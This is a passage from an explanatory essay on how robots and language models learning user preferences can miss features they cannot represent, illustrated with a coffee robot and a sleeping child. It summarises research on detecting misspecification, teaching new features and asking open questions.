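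The robot's probabilities still have to add up to 1, so the probability goes to some other account. Suppose the robot starts with four equally probable accounts, in each of which the user cares about a single feature, with a weight of 2. The bedroom is on the laptop's side of the table, so in every pair of paths the robot shows, the quieter path is also 0.5 farther from the laptop. The other three features are equal. The user always picks the quieter path. That choice has a probability of 0.73 under the laptop account and 0.50 under each of the others.

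| Choices so far | Cares about the laptop | Each of the other three accounts | Cares about noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| 1 | 33% | 22% | 0% |
| 5 | 69% | 10% | 0% |
| 10 | 94% | 2% | 0% |

The questions have reduced entropy from 2 bits to 0.44. But if someone moves the laptop to the other side of the table, the robot will swing away from it and carry the coffee past the bedroom door.

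Choosing questions by information gain doesn't help, because the calculation uses the same four accounts. None of them mentions noise, so a yes to "Does noise matter?" is equally likely under all four. The question therefore has zero gain, and the robot would rate it as useless.

The newest methods for the coffee robot have the same limit. In their May 2026 paper, Merker and colleagues look for neglected features within a list that they assume the robot already has, and they make the same assumption in their October follow-up. When the list lacks a feature, the variance test could even mislead the robot, because a user who always swings wide of the bedroom may seem to be attending to the laptop.

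### How far this applies to language models

A language model that interviews users in ordinary words has no list of features. It gives some probability to almost any sentence, so it doesn't strictly rule out a concern about noise. But it still has to write a question about noise. If each question had a 1% chance of being about noise, the subject would come up in only about 10% of ten-question interviews. The real chance could be lower, since models tend to stay on one subject.

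Language models do much better when the user brings up the feature. In the GATE study, a participant mentioned the motive of someone stealing bread, and GPT-4 could use that remark in its later predictions, whereas a robot with four fixed features would have no way to represent it.

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much faster an agent can learn from comments than from scores. In one example, the agent has to find a hidden sequence of correct steps. The table applies the paper's formulas to four steps with ten possibilities each. The numbers show how the difficulty grows, leaving out constant factors.

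| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Whether the whole sequence is right | 10,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | 40 |
| What the first wrong step should have been | 4 |
| The whole correct sequence | 1 |

However, the guarantee assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true description of the problem and that the agent can recognise which hypotheses conflict with a comment. Informative comments help the agent search its hypotheses faster, but they don't add new ones. Xu and colleagues have a language model write the hypotheses, so the agent is limited to those the model produces.

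The part of the system that acts must also be able to use the answer. GPT-4 can read "don't wake the baby" and predict which of two written plans the user would prefer. A robot arm needs a number for how much noise it would make on each path. It could measure noise with a microphone, or estimate it from the speed of its motors and their distance from the bedroom door. If it can do neither, it could repeat the user's wish and still take the noisy path. Telling the user that it can't measure noise would then be better than asking how much noise matters.

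### Noticing that no account fits

More varied pairs of paths would have exposed the problem in the example. If the quieter path had sometimes been closer to the laptop, the user's choices would have fitted none of the four accounts. A robot can treat a poor fit as a sign that a feature is missing.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to robot arms that people correct by pushing them. In its example, a person pushes the arm away from her body, which also lowers it slightly. The robot measures its height above the table but not its distance from people, so an ordinary learning method infers that she wants the arm closer to the table.

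The wasted effort is a clue that this is wrong. If she had wanted the arm lower, she could have pushed it straight down with less force. The robot therefore calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push:

β = k / (2 × (effort used − least effort needed))

Effort is the squared size of the push, and k is the number of joints, seven for this arm. β is still a measure of consistency, but now the robot estimates it from each push. Here are two invented pushes:

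| Push | Effort used | Least effort needed | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost straight down | 10 | 9.5 | 7 |
| Mostly sideways | 10 | 3 | 0.5 |

To interpret these figures, the researchers had 12 people correct either a feature that the robot measured or one that it didn't. The estimates were significantly higher when the robot measured the feature. The robot uses this data to calculate the probability that a new push concerns a feature it can measure, and changes its weights less when that probability is low.

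Another 12 people then corrected the robot in four tasks. In the two tasks where the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that learned from every push. In the other two, the robots did not differ significantly, so the caution did little harm. Participants also noticed fewer unwanted changes with the cautious robot. But they didn't feel that it understood the task any better, which makes sense because it had only avoided learning something false. For a user who keeps pushing the arm away from the bedroom, a robot that ignores every push is hardly an improvement.

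### When the confidence estimate fails

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to full demonstrations. The robot considers every combination of 19 possible lists of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. All the lists have the same overall size, because doubling the weights and halving β would otherwise give identical predictions. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every list, the robot can stop and ask for clarification.

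The robot in the tests measured the efficiency of the movement and the distances to the table and the laptop. Twelve people gave demonstrations in four situations.

| What people tried to show | Did the robot measure it? | What the robot concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right answer with high confidence for 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low confidence in every account |
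| The same, from a different starting position | No | High confidence that the laptop mattered, for some demonstrations |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right one from all 12 |

The third row is a real case of the sleeping-child problem. From the new starting position, some people kept the cup away from both their body and the laptop, so avoiding the laptop explained their movements well and the robot had no reason to ask. Others kept the cup away from their body but not the laptop, and the robot had low confidence in every explanation of their demonstrations. Combining all 12 lowered its confidence in the laptop explanation. Detecting a missing feature therefore depends on seeing the user act in situations where that feature and the known one would lead to different movements.

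In the last row, the robot measured the right feature but had trouble recognising it. Its formula adds up the cup's height at every point, so the ideal path drops straight to the table and then runs just above it. People lowered the cup gradually, which looked like poor performance. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave. If the user is choosing between paths, the robot could repeat a few of the pairs. A user with a reason that the robot can't represent would tend to choose the same path again, whereas random choices would often contradict each other.

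The 2020 paper also points out that missing features are harder to detect when the hypothesis space is more flexible, because some explanation will fit almost any single demonstration. This is a particular problem for language models, which can produce a plausible reason for nearly anything a person does. More data helps only if it comes from varied situations.

### Teaching the robot a new feature

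Once the robot suspects it is missing a feature, it can ask the user to teach it. More demonstrations of the whole task would teach the feature inefficiently, because each one mixes it with all the others. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more focused lesson called a feature trace. To teach distance from a laptop, the user places the arm directly above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The user doesn't have to give any numbers, and the robot assumes only that the feature gets weaker along the way.

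Even a short trace contains a lot of information, because each position should have a higher value than every later one. A trace with 31 positions, the average in the experiments, gives 465 ordered pairs. The robot trains a small neural network to predict the order, using the same formula as for choices between paths. It also trains the network to give similar values to the starting points of different traces, and similar values to their end points. The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and goes back to the push that it couldn't explain, which can now change the new weight.

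The researchers removed one feature at a time (the laptop, the table or the person) and had an expert teach it to the robot. They compared the result with a neural network that learned the reward from complete demonstrations, using the robot's remaining features and the positions of its joints and nearby objects. The robot that learned the feature first came closer to the true reward, however much data the two received. Four traces were enough to teach simple features such as the laptop well, but a feature that covered the space between two objects needed more.

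Twelve people new to the method also taught features, using a mouse to move a simulated arm. Their features were much better than random ones and not significantly worse than an expert's. When only one feature was missing, adding one taught this way still led to a better reward than the one the network learned from expert demonstrations on a real arm. This advantage disappeared when the whole reward was built on up to three such features. Using a mouse may partly explain this, since participants found it frustrating. Nearly all the participants were men, and all had a technical background, so other users might do worse.

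The researchers had also told the participants what to teach. A real user would have to work out what was bothering them and then how to show it. Bobu and colleagues give comfort as an example of something people may want but not know how to demonstrate.

The user could not teach this system about noise, because the network receives the positions of the joints and objects at a single moment, and motor noise depends on speed. The user could teach the robot to keep away from the bedroom door, which would often have the same effect. But the robot would then make a needless detour when the child was out, and might rush noisily past the sofa when the child was asleep there.

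### Having a language model name the feature

A user who can't name the missing feature may still be able to show better behaviour, and Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction requires only that. In this method, GPT-4o compares the robot's path with the user's. Peng and colleagues tested it on the four features of the coffee task, leaving out one at a time, and compared it with two versions in which GPT-4o listed features in advance, without comparing paths. The scores are for new destinations and range from 0 (worst path) to 1 (best).

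| Feature left out | GPT-4o compares paths | GPT-4o lists features in advance | GPT-4o also sets the weights | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Height above table | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Cup upright | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Distance to person | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

Comparing the paths helped most with the laptop, but with the person it was no better than listing features and weights. Each score comes from only three repetitions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The lists made in advance did worse mainly because they included many irrelevant features. In a real room with a plant, an apple, a towel and a textbook, GPT-4o listed the robot's position relative to every object, and the advantage of comparing paths grew.

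The test made the missing feature fairly easy to find. GPT-4o received the positions of only two objects, the laptop and the person, and had to name a feature that code could calculate from the robot's position. If the user's path avoided the noise near the bedroom, GPT-4o would probably name the laptop, as the robot with four accounts did. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only when the language model's expectations match what the user wants.

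The method never asks the user anything, but two questions could make it safer. After GPT-4o names a feature, the robot could check it with a question such as "Were you avoiding the laptop?" Before it stops looking for missing features, it could show the user its new path and ask whether anything is still wrong, which the user can answer without being able to name what is missing.

The newer *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the whole reward function as code based on expert behaviour, and to improve the code through repeated rounds of changes and selection. It produced accurate rewards in simulated movement, grid-world and Android phone tasks. Reading the code would be a useful check, because a user with some programming knowledge could notice that it leaves out noise, although missing features are harder to spot than incorrect code.

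### Leaving room for something else

A robot can also assume from the start that its list may be incomplete. Suppose the coffee robot gives 10% of its initial probability to "something else" and divides the rest equally among the four accounts. It doesn't know what the other concern might be, so under "something else" it assigns every choice a probability of 0.5.

If the user answers truthfully, the question "Does anything else matter?" now has an information gain of 0.47 bits instead of zero. But after the ten choices in the first example, the laptop accounted for the choices so well that the probability of "something else" has fallen to 0.9% and the gain to 0.08 bits. So designers should have the robot ask an open question early, and not leave its timing entirely to the calculation.

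"What else should I be careful about?" is better than a yes-or-no version, because a bare yes doesn't identify the feature. It also makes sense to ask again after the user has seen a few paths, since people often notice omissions only when they see examples. The GATE study did not separately test a final "anything else?", so it is unclear how often that question reveals a new feature.

KnowNo's "an option not listed here" makes similar room for unforeseen actions, but the robot consults the user only when more than one option passes the threshold. If only the shortest route for bringing the coffee passes, the robot sets off without asking. Calibration doesn't fix this, because the people who marked the right option in the calibration scenes may not have considered a sleeping child either. If they didn't, the noisy route counts as correct, and the robot can meet its target error rate even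 though it wakes the child.

### When the user has not thought of it either

These safeguards mostly help with features that the user can name or show. The table separates them from features that neither side has considered.

| | The user has the feature in mind | The user has not considered it |
|---|---|---|
| **The system can represent it** | A feature question or a choice can settle how much it matters | A feature question can remind the user |
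| **The system can't represent it yet** | An open question, a correction or a feature trace can bring it in | Someone has to come across it, in an example or in practice |

A language model can invent an unusual example, or edge case, to test the limits of a preference. Edge cases can sometimes help with the bottom right cell, as when the bread case in GATE led a participant to think of revenge. This is only one anecdote, and the participant may have had the concern all along. Most of the new considerations that GATE's questions raised for participants belong in the top right cell, because GPT-4 had thought of them.

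Edge cases can miss features the system has not thought of, because the model invents them from what it already considers important. A written case about carrying coffee past a bedroom won't remind anyone of motor noise unless the model mentions it or the user happens to imagine it. Choosing cases by information gain makes this worse, because it favours differences in features already on the list. It would make sense to reserve a few cases for random changes in the background, such as the time of day, who is at home and what is happening in the next room. Most of these cases would waste the user's time, so this is worth doing only where a mistake could be serious.

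Trial runs can reveal things that no written case includes. Participants in the October coffee study compared paths in a simulator, where they could not have heard a real arm's motors. A slow run in the user's own home with an empty cup would make the noise obvious within seconds. The user might then stop the arm before they can explain what is wrong. If so, the robot should ask an open question before it changes any of its weights.

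Researchers would have to follow people after the interview to find out whether edge cases uncover features that nobody had considered. They could give half the users edge cases and the other half the same number of ordinary ones, let both groups use the system for a few weeks, and count the complaints about features that had never come up in the interview. GATE's tests could not measure this, because the researchers chose the test cases in advance and participants judged them straight after the interview.
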